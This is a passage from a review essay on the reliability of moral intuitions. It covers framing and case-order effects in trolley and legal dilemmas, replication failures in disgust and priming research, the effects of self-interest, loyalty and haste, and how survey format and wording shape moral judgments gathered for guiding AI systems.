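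Nineteen of the articles tested the same people with both wordings, and their average effect size was 0.67. This can't be compared with the 0.50, because it divides the average change by the spread of individual changes rather than by the spread of ratings. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 75% of people moved in the expected direction and 25% moved the other way. The split would be even if the wording had no effect. Some of the movement in the unexpected direction must be noise, but it still casts doubt on Demaree-Cotton's assumption that nobody moves that way, and therefore on the subtraction she used to get 80%.

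Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing effect in a within-subjects study and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. The word "some" is important because the evidence on order shows that changing the order of cases can greatly change one verdict and leave a closely related one unchanged.

### Which trolley verdicts move

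Psychologists usually study order effects with two versions of the trolley problem, Switch and Footbridge. Switch is the lever case. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five people is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of acting in Switch, and fewer approve in Footbridge.

The order in which people judge Switch and Footbridge mainly changes their verdict on Switch. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% found diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged Switch first, but only 78% did after judging Footbridge. Just under half approved of pushing the man in either order. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) reanalyzed Petrinovich and O'Neill's 1996 data and found a similar pattern. On a scale from −5 to +5, agreement with diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 when that case came first, but 1.5 when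 it followed two cases in which saving five patients meant killing a healthy person, in one by scanning his brain and in the other by taking his organs. Ratings of those two cases hardly changed with order.

Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own trolley experiment with fifty participants in Göttingen. This is the small study whose large effects Demaree-Cotton doubted. The experiment placed three cases between Footbridge and Switch so that each case differed only slightly from the next. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether the agent should act. Footbridge averaged 2.16 in both orders, but Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. Moving Switch from first to last raised the share who opposed diverting the trolley from 32% to 68%.

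People who first disapproved of acting were much more likely to keep that answer in later cases than people who first approved. Of the 20 who began by opposing the push in Footbridge, only 3 came to favor acting at any point in the series. Of the 17 who began by approving of acting in Switch, 11 disapproved by the time they reached Footbridge.

Wiegmann and colleagues also asked 100 other students about one case each. These students' answers closely matched the ratings of people who began with Switch, so in this series, starting with Footbridge shifted later ratings away from what people say about a case on its own. Showing each person a single case could avoid this shift and make the answers comparable, but it would not show that judgments of single cases are correct.

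The size of the reversal is uncertain because only 25 people were tested in each order, and the gradual series was designed to make it large. The direction is much better supported because several earlier studies had found it, some by accident. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that professional philosophers are no less subject to the order effect. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) were more guarded about their own findings, writing in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* that the effects of wording and order "were not always large nor did they always appear".

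### Why a first case changes the second

The obvious explanation, a desire for consistency, seems incomplete. Someone who has just refused to kill one person to save five may feel bound to refuse again, but consistency alone would also predict that approving in Switch makes people more willing to push the man, and it generally doesn't. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell make a stronger claim, treating such changes in judgment as evidence that people revise their moral opinions by reasoning about consistency. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* points out that the three papers they cite for this all concern order effects.

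Wiegmann and colleagues suggest two reasons why order affects judgments of Switch more than judgments of Footbridge. The first is that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission, so only those who start with Footbridge are likely to formulate a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which they then apply to Switch. The second is that pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction that later cases do not change, while the reaction to Switch is milder and easier to influence. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

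A third possibility is that one case draws attention to a fact people would otherwise overlook in the other. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, compared this with the consistency explanation in five studies with 1,023 participants. In the first study, participants acted as judges deciding whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life on the premises so that surgeons could use his organs to save two others. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% of those who judged his case first granted the request, compared with 39% of those who had already judged a patient with depression. Approval for the patient with depression changed less, from 21% when his case came first to 9% when it came second.

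The second study concerned shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a crewmate. In one case, the captain lost a fair draw and let the others kill him. In the other, the captain and the mate killed the apprentice in his sleep. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the reasonableness of the defense in the apprentice case at 51.5 when they judged that case first, and at 36.2 when they had already judged the milder one. A desire for consistency can't explain this result, because judging the milder case first made the two verdicts differ more. The result fits better with the idea that comparing cases reveals overlooked facts, but Troop and Lagnado failed to reproduce the effect when they tried to make the relevant facts more prominent in other ways.

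In both studies, every case received a lower average rating when it came second than when it came first, although only two of the four drops were statistically significant on the rating scale. Part of the reason may be that people become stricter after making a first decision. That cannot be the full explanation, because Footbridge ratings in Göttingen were the same whether the case came first or last.

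A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that framing effects generally arise because people often hold several contradictory intuitions, not because their judgments shift randomly with every small influence. Someone considering Switch may have a settled belief that it is better to save more lives and an equally settled belief that killing is wrong. The preceding case could then affect which belief guides the answer without changing either belief. If so, measuring the verdict more carefully would not resolve the conflict, because the person has no single underlying answer.

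### Which judgments change least

Judgments of everyday wrongs seem to change little when only the moral vocabulary changes. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked 740 people in the United States about 15 cases. Each person judged every act using one of four adjectives ("wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy"), and half of the participants saw "morally" in front of it. On a nine-point scale, average condemnation ranged only from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". Neither the adjective nor the adverb had a detectable effect on judgments of lying, drunk driving, or keeping money from a lost wallet.

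The vocabulary mattered more for acts that break a taboo or cause disgust. Participants' average condemnation of eating strange food sloppily was 4.09 when the question left out "morally" and 3.37 when it included the word. They also rated victimless acts such as incest between siblings about half a point lower for blameworthiness than for wrongness. Neither difference moved the average across the midpoint of the scale, so the wording mostly changed the strength of the judgments, which is the kind of change Andow warns about. These differences are also weak evidence of error, because "wrong" and "blameworthy" differ slightly in meaning and a person can sensibly answer the two questions differently.

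In the same experiment, the order of the trolley cases made a bigger difference than any reported for the choice of adjective or adverb. Average condemnation was 3.73 when Switch came first and 4.90 when Footbridge did. O'Hara and colleagues found no general order effect for lying, drunk driving or the victimless acts. In the used-car study, though, order did change how people compared lying to a friend with lying to a stranger.

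Order and wording do not always affect verdicts on questions that divide people. Lanteri's participants split almost evenly on Footbridge, yet the order made hardly any difference to the totals. In these experiments, the verdicts that change most are those that permit serious harm for a good purpose, especially when a similar but more troubling case comes first. Other changes in presentation have little effect. In two preregistered studies, for example, German participants gave much the same verdicts whether they read moral dilemmas in German or in English. The way people are asked to respond matters more, since *Moral preference reversals* reports that people can reverse their judgments when they rate cases separately rather than side by side.

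Some philosophers hope to avoid the problem by relying on judgments about which facts matter morally, rather than on verdicts about what to do. Philip Stratton-Lake predicted that framing would not affect such judgments. He expected people to agree that one death counts against acting and five saved lives count in favor, whatever they decided about the trolley. Six online experiments published in 2018 tested this prediction with almost 1,400 British participants. Changing the agent from "you" to a woman called Abigail made no detectable difference. The order of the cases had mostly small and inconsistent effects, but people who had already considered pushing a man off a bridge tended to agree less that saving five lives was a reason to act in Switch.

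Participants also agreed less than Stratton-Lake expected. In the first experiment, about a quarter did not agree that causing a death counts against an act. When the same people judged both Switch and a footbridge case, 20% gave inconsistent answers about whether saving five lives counts in favor of acting, and 17% about whether one death counts against it, although both cases included both facts. Some may have misread the question as asking for an overall verdict. A later study reran two of the experiments with measures to prevent unintended readings, and agreement rose significantly.

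Judgments about what matters therefore look steadier than verdicts, though the evidence is limited. Freedman and colleagues first asked which facts about a patient should count in allocating kidneys. A hospital could learn from the answers that it should consider both age and drinking habits, but not how much drinking should outweigh a forty-year difference in age. To learn that, researchers still have to ask people to choose between patients, and those choices are verdicts, which wording and order can change.

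## Whether moral judgment is worse in daily life than in the laboratory

Wording and order are part of a question, so they affect people wherever someone asks it. Cecchini and colleagues single out everyday environments as bad for moral intuitions, so their claim is about the surroundings in which people judge. Nobody seems to have compared the errors the same people make on the same moral questions in a laboratory and in their ordinary lives. The claim therefore depends on whether particular features of daily life disturb moral judgment and whether an experiment would keep them out. The main candidates are disgust and mood, self-interest, group loyalty, haste, and the rewards for outrage on social media.

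### Disgust, mood and priming

For about a decade, experiments on disgust seemed to be the best evidence that surroundings distort moral judgment. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (2005), Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a flash of disgust when they read an ordinary word such as "often". Participants then condemned misdeeds more harshly if the description contained the word. Some even found fault with a student who "often" picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Other experimenters used foul smells, dirty desks and unpleasant film clips, and several reported similar results.

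In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) gathered every experiment they could find in which the disgust had nothing to do with the moral question. Across 50 studies, 19 of them unpublished, disgust made judgments harsher by an average of *d* = 0.11. If half of people would normally condemn an act, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 54%. The average was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. When they applied trim and fill, a correction for publication bias, to the published studies, the average fell to −0.01. They treat even 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had flaws that could have inflated it.

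They also found a slightly larger effect, 0.21, on judgments of innocent acts like Dan's, but only 13 studies had tested this. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two later experiments, with 87 and 510 participants, that found evidence against any effect on judgments of innocent or wrong acts.

Tastes and smells had produced the strongest effects in Landy and Goodwin's collection, so a bitter drink should have had a good chance of showing that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. In a 2011 experiment with 57 people, those who drank a bitter herbal tonic condemned six acts much more harshly than those who drank water (*d* = 1.09). *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, reports eleven repeat studies with 1,137 people in total. The acts included shoplifting, taking bribes, and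 cooking and eating one's dead dog. On a 100-point scale, condemnation averaged 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. In one analysis the tonic group was about three points harsher than the water group, but in none was it harsher than the punch group, so disgust is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

A recent review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It combined 101 studies and found an average effect of 0.40 on a measure very close to *d*. However, 40 of these studies measured how easily people are disgusted in general. The other 61, which concerned disgust felt at the time, averaged 0.30. Salvo and colleagues searched only for peer-reviewed work, so they left out unpublished studies, in which Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect. Their tests gave little sign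 of publication bias, but such tests are hard to interpret when results vary as much as these did. The average effect of a dirty or disgusting setting, the form of disgust people would most often encounter in daily life, was only 0.05.

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people, so sensitivity to disgust accounts for about 5% of the variation in moral judgments. This sensitivity is a lasting difference between people, and they would bring it into a laboratory.

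The disgust research was part of a larger body of work on priming, in which a cue that people barely notice is supposed to change their judgments or behavior. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, recalls that many researchers once took both priming and framing as evidence that almost anything can sway human judgment. Many priming findings in social psychology have since failed to replicate, while framing effects have replicated. Klein and colleagues (2014) tested both on the same people in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. The disease problem produced a framing effect of about 0.6. Earlier experiments had reported that pictures of the American flag or of money shifted political and social attitudes, but in this study they had almost no effect.

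Mood may have some influence on moral judgment. In *Effects of Incidental Emotions on Moral Dilemma Judgments* (2018), Gawronski and colleagues made people happy, sad or angry before showing them moral dilemmas. Happy participants gave less weight to moral rules, but sadness and anger had no clear effect. However, people can also arrive at a laboratory in a good mood, and an experimenter cannot easily prevent this.

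These results weaken the case for the laboratory. A clean, quiet room would improve people's judgment if a dirty desk made them condemn strangers, but it does not reduce the effects of wording and order, the influences that have replicated best. Knobe compares framing effects to visual illusions, which persist even when people know about them.

### Self-interest and loyalty

Self-interest is a stronger candidate for what might make moral judgment worse in daily life. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested its effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, and gave both sides the same 27 pages of case material. Each pair then tried to agree on a settlement, and delay cost both of them money. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the material, 28% failed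 to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterward. The pairs who learned their roles first also disagreed more about what a judge would award.

Both groups had the same stake in the result by the time they bargained, so the difference must come from how they had read the evidence. Experiments on moral intuitions can avoid this problem by asking about strangers, as most do. In daily life people usually can't avoid it, because flatmates who have to decide whether a split of the rent is fair are also the ones who pay it. This is the best support for Cecchini and colleagues' view, although the evidence comes from a laboratory.

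Loyalty can similarly influence what people think happened. For *"They Saw a Protest"* (2012), Kahan and colleagues showed 202 Americans a video of a demonstration and asked them to decide, as jurors would, whether the police had been right to break it up. Half heard that the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and the rest heard that they were opposing the ban on openly gay soldiers outside a military recruitment center. In both groups, participants who disliked the supposed cause were more likely to report that the protesters had blocked or threatened people.

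Everyone watched the same video, so at least some of them were wrong about the facts. It is harder to tell whether loyalty causes error when people agree about the facts. In *Moral punishment in everyday life*, Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues asked people about immoral acts they had come across in daily life. They wanted less punishment the closer they were to the wrongdoer, and more the closer they were to the victim. A strict impartialist would call this bias, while someone who thinks that friends owe each other patience would call part of it appropriate, and the data can't show who is right. The kidney surgeon's fondness for Patient A is easier to assess, because almost everyone agrees that a surgeon should ignore it.

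### Haste

Time pressure has little effect on answers to standard moral dilemmas, even though it seems an obvious cause of bad judgment. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög and colleagues gave four trolley-type dilemmas to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some had to answer quickly, some had to wait, and others answered while doing a distracting second task. Neither the time limit nor the distraction changed their moral judgments. Some smaller experiments had found that people in a hurry approve less often of killing one person to save several, so the question is not fully settled.

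A trolley dilemma, however, gives people every relevant fact in a few lines. Haste probably does more harm when people have to find the facts themselves. The surgeon at 3 a.m. had no time to read the charts, and a quick judgment would probably have done less harm if he had already known both patients well.

*"From Jerusalem to Jericho"* (1973), a field experiment, supports this explanation. Darley and Batson sent 40 theology students to another building, past a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. Of those who believed they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Darley and Batson suggest that some of the hurried students did not realize that the man might need help. If so, their moral views could still have been sound. Experiments that give people a complete description of the case cannot detect this kind of failure to notice. The sample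 was small, however, and the study measured helping rather than moral judgment.

### Outrage online

People now make many everyday moral judgments on social media, where strangers can reward them with likes and shares. Brady and colleagues (2021), in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, used software to identify outrage in 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users. People whose outraged posts attracted more likes and shares than usual tended to express more outrage later. The researchers also ran two experiments on a simulated platform where they controlled the rewards, and participants again learned to post what earned approval.

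The experiments make it likely that the rewards cause the behavior, but they do not show that the posters' judgments became less accurate. Outrage is sometimes the right response, and people can express it without feeling much of it. In a later study, Brady and colleagues messaged Twitter users soon after they had posted and asked how outraged they had been. Readers of the same posts thought the writers were more outraged than the writers reported. Public posts are therefore a poor record of moral intuitions, so researchers have some reason to ask people privately instead.

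### Moral judgment in real settings

Studies of everyday life can show which moral questions people face. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) sent signals to the phones of 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. They had in 28.9% of 13,240 reports. Half of the events concerned care or harm, and a quarter concerned fairness or honesty.

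In the study by Hofmann and colleagues, participants were more than twice as likely to hear about an immoral act from others as about a moral one. People who hear about an act this way have to judge it from a secondhand account, often from someone involved in the dispute. That could easily lead to mistakes, but the researchers did not check what had really happened.

They also did not set out to test for error. They recorded what participants called moral or immoral and changed nothing about the circumstances. Their closest evidence of an irrelevant influence is that people who had done a good deed earlier in the day were more likely than average to report a bad one later. The good deed may have made people more lenient toward themselves, but the finding concerns what they did rather than how they judged it, and people with eventful days might report more of both. Bollich (2015) adds that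 self-reports are no substitute for measuring moral behavior, and that behavior in a laboratory may not match behavior outside it.

Online forums offer much larger collections of cases. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analyzed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The most common dilemmas concerned what people owe to relatives, friends and others they have a relationship with. Commenters condemned dishonesty most widely. Few of these conflicts resemble a trolley problem. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, which draws on the same forum, also notes that philosophers' thought experiments often lack the complexity of real life.

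Researchers can use the forum to see where people disagree, but not to determine who is right. Every commenter reads only one side's account, written by someone with an interest in looking good, and can see earlier comments. If 80% of commenters blame the writer, the other 20% may have noticed something the majority missed. Researchers could test for error by randomly changing an irrelevant detail in the posts, but this would require an experiment.

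A study of Israeli judges illustrates the problem of studying judgment without random assignment. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings, most of them on parole. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. This pattern suggested that hunger or fatigue affected the rulings, but critics replied that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who seldom succeed, tended to appear just before the breaks. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect differences between the cases, and the rulings alone are not enough to determine how much.

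### Two readings of the evidence

Most of the evidence that moral judgment is unreliable comes from experiments, many of them about runaway trolleys and deadly diseases. These experiments show that people make errors under controlled conditions, but not whether they make more in daily life. There are two plausible answers to that question.

On the pessimistic reading, daily life adds its own influences to those of wording and order. A person may hear a slanted story about a rival from a friend, late at night, while an audience waits for a reaction. The total effect depends on whether the influences push in the same direction. Suppose ten independent influences each shift a judgment by 0.1 standard deviations. If their directions are random, they largely cancel out, and the typical net shift is about 0.3 standard deviations (0.1 × √10). If they all push the same way, the shift is one standard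 deviation. Smells, moods and the order of the day's events probably push in random directions. Self-interest, loyalty and the approval of friends often favor the same side, so their effects are more likely to add up.

The optimistic reading is that familiar problems and firm attitudes protect people from the effects of presentation. Hardly anyone has had to choose between one stranger and five on a railway track, so small changes in presentation could easily affect the answer. People have much more practice with broken promises and unfair shares. Outside the laboratory they can also ask what happened, hear the other side, and change their minds the next day. The wording experiments give this reading some support, since judgments of lying and drunk driving barely changed with the moral vocabulary. But order still affected opinions of the used-car story, which is a very ordinary moral problem.

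Everyday moral judgment can be good in some cases and poor in others. Someone may judge very well whether a colleague treated a stranger unfairly but judge poorly whether she treated the same colleague unfairly herself. Self-interest and one-sided information are the best-supported causes of extra error in daily life, and experimenters can remove both by asking disinterested people about fully described cases. There is much less reason to think that ordinary places, smells and moods do much harm. The broad claim that everyday environments make intuitions worse is therefore unproven, but there is good support for the narrower claim that people judge worse when they have a stake in the answer.

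### Whether moral life trains good intuitions

Psychologists have asked more generally when to trust quick judgments. Daniel Kahneman, who devised the disease problem with Tversky, was known for documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying people with excellent intuitions, such as a fire commander who pulled his crew out of a house moments before the floor collapsed, without knowing that the fire was in the basement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players usually meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, however experienced they are.

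Parts of moral life meet these conditions quite well. A child who mocks a friend sees the friend's face fall within a second, and by adulthood most people have had thousands of lessons in what hurts, what reassures and what breaks trust. The surgeon, by contrast, will learn whether the transplant worked but never how the other patient would have done with the same kidney. Even if he could, he could not learn from any later event whether thirty years with waiting patients had taught him the right balance between age and need.

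People usually learn whether others approve of their moral judgments, not whether the judgments are right, and this can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself, and every new case seemed to confirm his skill. Approval on social media can have a similar effect. Someone who denounces a stranger and receives a thousand likes gets fast, clear feedback, whether or not the stranger did anything wrong.

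The philosopher Peter Railton gives a more favorable account in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). He argues that the emotions behind intuitions belong to a learning system that tracks risks and rewards and adjusts to experience, much like a skilled driver's sense of the road. He reconsiders a well-known case in which a brother and sister sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, and come to no harm. People condemn it but struggle to say why, which Haidt and others took as a sign that feeling comes first and reasons are added later. Railton compares the siblings to two people who play Russian roulette and survive. Nobody got hurt, but it is reasonable to condemn the risk they took. People can respond intuitively to such a risk even if they cannot name it.

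The neuroscientist John Allman and the philosopher James Woodward defend trained intuition in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care about Them?* (2008). They regard moral intuition as a form of social intuition, which draws on the brain systems people use to read one another's feelings and intentions. Experience improves it, and it can take in more features of a situation than a person could weigh consciously. They therefore expect it to work badly in cases far from anything people have experienced. On their view, conflicting answers to trolley problems are weak evidence against the reliability of intuitions about friends, patients or colleagues.

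These defenses work best for the parts of morality that depend on predicting harm, trust and other people's reactions, because experience can correct mistakes about these. They are less convincing about how to weigh one person's claim against another's. A learning system also absorbs whatever its surroundings teach. A child raised among people who treat one caste as unclean learns the prejudice thoroughly, because the examples are consistent and others promptly correct any lapse.

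If Allman and Woodward are right, the familiarity of a problem matters most, wherever people judge it. That creates a difficulty for the plan to ask people about AI. Almost everyone has practice in judging whether a friend should keep a secret, but few have had years of feedback on how a driverless car should divide risk between its passengers and a cyclist. Removing every distraction from an experiment cannot supply that experience. Participants' confidence is not a substitute for it either. Kahneman and Klein warn that people often feel just as sure of their judgments in fields where they have had no chance to learn.

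## Choosing the setting and the form of the question

Researchers can record people's moral judgments in a laboratory or through an online survey. In the experiments that McDonald and colleagues combined, the average effect of wording was nearly the same in person (*d* = 0.499) and online (*d* = 0.503). This comparison doesn't favor the laboratory, although Cecchini and colleagues trust controlled experiments to give stable answers.

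They added this comparison while analyzing the data, and participants were not randomly assigned to take part in person or online. It also rests on 202 estimates from in-person studies but only 31 from online ones. Given how widely the results vary, the true averages could differ by a little over 0.1 in either direction. Still, online participants answer at home or on the train, in whatever mood and company they happen to be in, so this comes close to comparing the laboratory with everyday surroundings. It gives no evidence that a controlled room reduces the influence of wording.

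A laboratory keeps out noise and interruptions, but participants read the same words there as at home, so the wording can still affect their answers. To reduce this effect, the experimenter has to rewrite the question, or show different versions to different people and compare the answers. A supervised room helps when a study needs special equipment or when participants must not consult anyone. For most surveys of moral opinion, an online study's ability to reach people in many regions matters more, and Cecchini and colleagues also want this wider reach.

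### Making sure people answer the intended question

Some apparent disagreement in moral surveys comes from people misreading the question. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh (2021) suspected that some participants in the 2018 experiments on Stratton-Lake's prediction took "counts against" to mean "makes it wrong". Someone who thinks the bystander should divert the trolley might then deny that the one death counts against diverting it, even if she considers that death a serious harm.

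Dabbagh reran two of the experiments with 826 people. About half saw the original text, and the others saw a version with three main changes. They first said whether the agent should act, so that they could record their overall verdict separately. They then responded to statements reworded so that they would evaluate each fact on its own, ignoring the act's other effects. They could only agree or disagree with these statements, instead of answering on the original six-point scale.

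| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the statements, first experiment | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement with the statements, second experiment | 66% | 87% |
| Inconsistent between Switch and Footbridge, first experiment | 23% | 10% |
| Inconsistent between Switch and Footbridge, second experiment | 26% | 12% |
| Agreed that saving five counts in favor in Switch, when it came first | 91% | 95% |
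| The same, when Switch came after Footbridge | 62% | 93% |

The order effect shrank from 29 percentage points to two. Agreement also came close to its practical limit, since only about 90% of the same participants correctly named the smallest of three people from a one-line description. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore be due to carelessness.

Dabbagh made the changes together, so we can't tell from the results which of them mattered. One change may also have led people toward the answer, because the revised statement described the death as "a negative aspect" of the act before asking whether they agreed. And when nearly everyone accepts a statement, the order of the cases can't change the answers much. Still, misreading is a plausible cause of much of the original disagreement, and experimenters can easily guard against it by asking people, as Mandel did, what they took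 the question to mean.

### Rating, choosing and matching

People who understand a question can still answer it differently when the form of the answer changes. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) showed this in six studies with 719 participants. Most of the studies compared two acts. In one, the agent kills a person directly and violently to save many others, usually a hundred. In the other, the agent kills a person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few, usually five.

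When people rated only one kind of act, they thought the direct killing was worse, but when they rated both acts on the same page, the difference reversed. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, a poster on the same research by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, gives the average ratings from a study with 305 people, with higher ratings meaning more right. The direct killing averaged 0.13 and the indirect one 1.32 when seen separately, compared with 0.59 and 0.50 when seen together. The second gap is tiny, so in this study it would be safer to say that seeing both acts removed a clear preference for the indirect killing than that it created a preference for the direct one. A likely explanation is that a reader can feel the horror of a violent killing without any comparison, but needs to see "five" next to "a hundred" to notice how many more people the violent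 killing saves.

A format called matching produced larger shifts. The experimenter leaves out one of the numbers, and the participant fills in the number that would make the two acts equally right. Suppose a participant writes that a direct killing would have to save 30 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five. Her answer implies that a direct killing that saves a hundred is better than the indirect killing. Matching answers implied this in 92% of cases, but people who chose between the two acts preferred the direct killing in only 60%. In another study, the figures were 93% for matching and 53% for ratings.

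The same people also gave different answers depending on the task. When 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, their matching answers favored the direct killing in 86% of cases, compared with 53% when they chose or rated. Choosing and rating gave almost the same results (54% and 52%), so not every change of format affects the answers.

Matching requires people to give a number, which probably makes them think harder about numbers. It also gives no good option to someone who believes that no number of lives could justify the killing, since she has to write something. The other formats can skew answers too. Rating cases one at a time hides comparisons that may be relevant, and choosing between two cases makes people rank them even if they think both are equally bad. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments in the moment. On a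 slightly weaker reading that would also fit, people may hold conflicting intuitions, as they seem to about Switch, and have no settled view of how many lives would justify violence until a task requires one.

On either reading, researchers can't find a neutral format that reveals the rate. In the kidney survey, Freedman and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of patients. If they had asked how much younger a heavy drinker would have to be to have an equal claim, people might well have given age more weight. The best format may be the one that most resembles the decision the answers will guide. A kidney program always compares patients with each other, so side-by-side choices suit it. A chatbot deciding whether to answer a dangerous request usually has only one request to judge, so questions about single cases may suit it better. When two formats produce different answers, the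 difference is worth reporting, because a model fitted to only one of them would make people's judgments look more certain than they are.

### Asking about a machine or its makers

Researchers designing surveys about AI must also decide whose conduct people should judge. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 adults in the United States about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. Diverting it would save them but kill a fifth miner on a side rail. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it. In the last version, the questions were about programming a robot to divert the train.

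| Whose conduct people judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Approval of the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. Approval fell by 9 or 10 points when the text mentioned that engineers had programmed the robot. The engineers also received less approval than the robot with no stated programmer, by 13 points on the second question. They received about 8 points less than the repairman on both questions, but this difference is less certain because it is right at the edge of statistical significance.

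The drop for the robot looks like a framing effect, since every repair robot has a programmer whether or not the text mentions one. Judging the engineers differently from a repairman is easier to defend, because a repairman makes one decision in a few seconds, while an engineer has months to think and sets a rule for every future accident. Chen and Xie suggest that people may object to turning a tragic exception into a policy, or to giving a machine such a decision at all. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they tested only one scenario in one country.

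For a closely divided question about self-driving cars, a gap of this size could change the majority. "What should the car do?" and "What should the manufacturer program the car to do?" are both reasonable questions, but the second is closer to the choice that developers face. The choice of verb also matters. In the same experiment, 132 people gave different answers about whether the agent should divert the train and whether doing so was permissible. Of these, 89 thought the agent should divert it even though it was impermissible. Some may have been confused, and others may have thought that every option was wrong and this one was the least bad. A survey with a single yes-or-no question would not reveal this.

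### Letting people decline to choose

Most surveys of moral choices make people pick one of two options. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people don't have to pick. They gave two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30% of the time.

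People who chose a coin flip were often leaning toward one patient, but did not think that their leaning should decide who got the kidney. Ignoring the coin flips, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, therefore gave a different result from making people choose. Both methods rely on the common assumption that people are undecided only when two options seem about equally good. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes. In the group that could choose a coin flip, that share was 89% with the coin flips left out and 77% with them split equally. Assuming that the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips must have gone to the more popular patient when people had to choose.

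McElfresh and colleagues describe a case in which two patients need a kidney and differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Across their studies, people overwhelmingly favored the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A program trained on the forced choices would learn to give the kidney to the lighter drinker nearly every time, although most people think the difference is too small to matter.

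People also choose the coin for different reasons. McElfresh and colleagues expressed several of these reasons as mathematical models and fitted them to answers from a larger survey, in which each person compared 40 pairs of patients. In one model, a person assigns each patient a value, *u*, and the coin has a fixed appeal, λ. The probabilities of choosing the first patient, the second patient and the coin are proportional to *e*<sup>*u*₁ − *u*₂</sup>, *e*<sup>*u*₂ − *u*₁</sup> and *e*<sup>λ</sup>. If λ is 1 and the patients' values differ by 0.5, the person flips the coin 55% of the time. If the values differ by 2, the person flips it 27% of the time.

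That model fits someone who flips a coin when the patients seem similar. In another model, a person flips when both patients have strong claims, even if one claim is stronger. Among the 106 participants who used the coin at least once, the first model predicted best for 29 and the second for 22. For another 30, the best predictor was a small neural network, which predicted answers without explaining them. Each fit used only 20 answers, so any one person's classification is uncertain, but no single reason explains everyone's use of the coin.

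Some people may choose to flip a coin to avoid responsibility or effort, and researchers learn less from any coin flip than from a direct choice about how people weigh age against drinking. Researchers could recover some of this information with a follow-up question, asking those who chose the coin which way they leaned and why they would not act on it.

An AI system may still fail to learn when to hold back from choosing. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that language models, all of them older ones by late 2026, rarely took the option to flip a coin instead of choosing. Training four smaller models on human answers made them flip more often, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in over three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

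### Hypothetical and real choices

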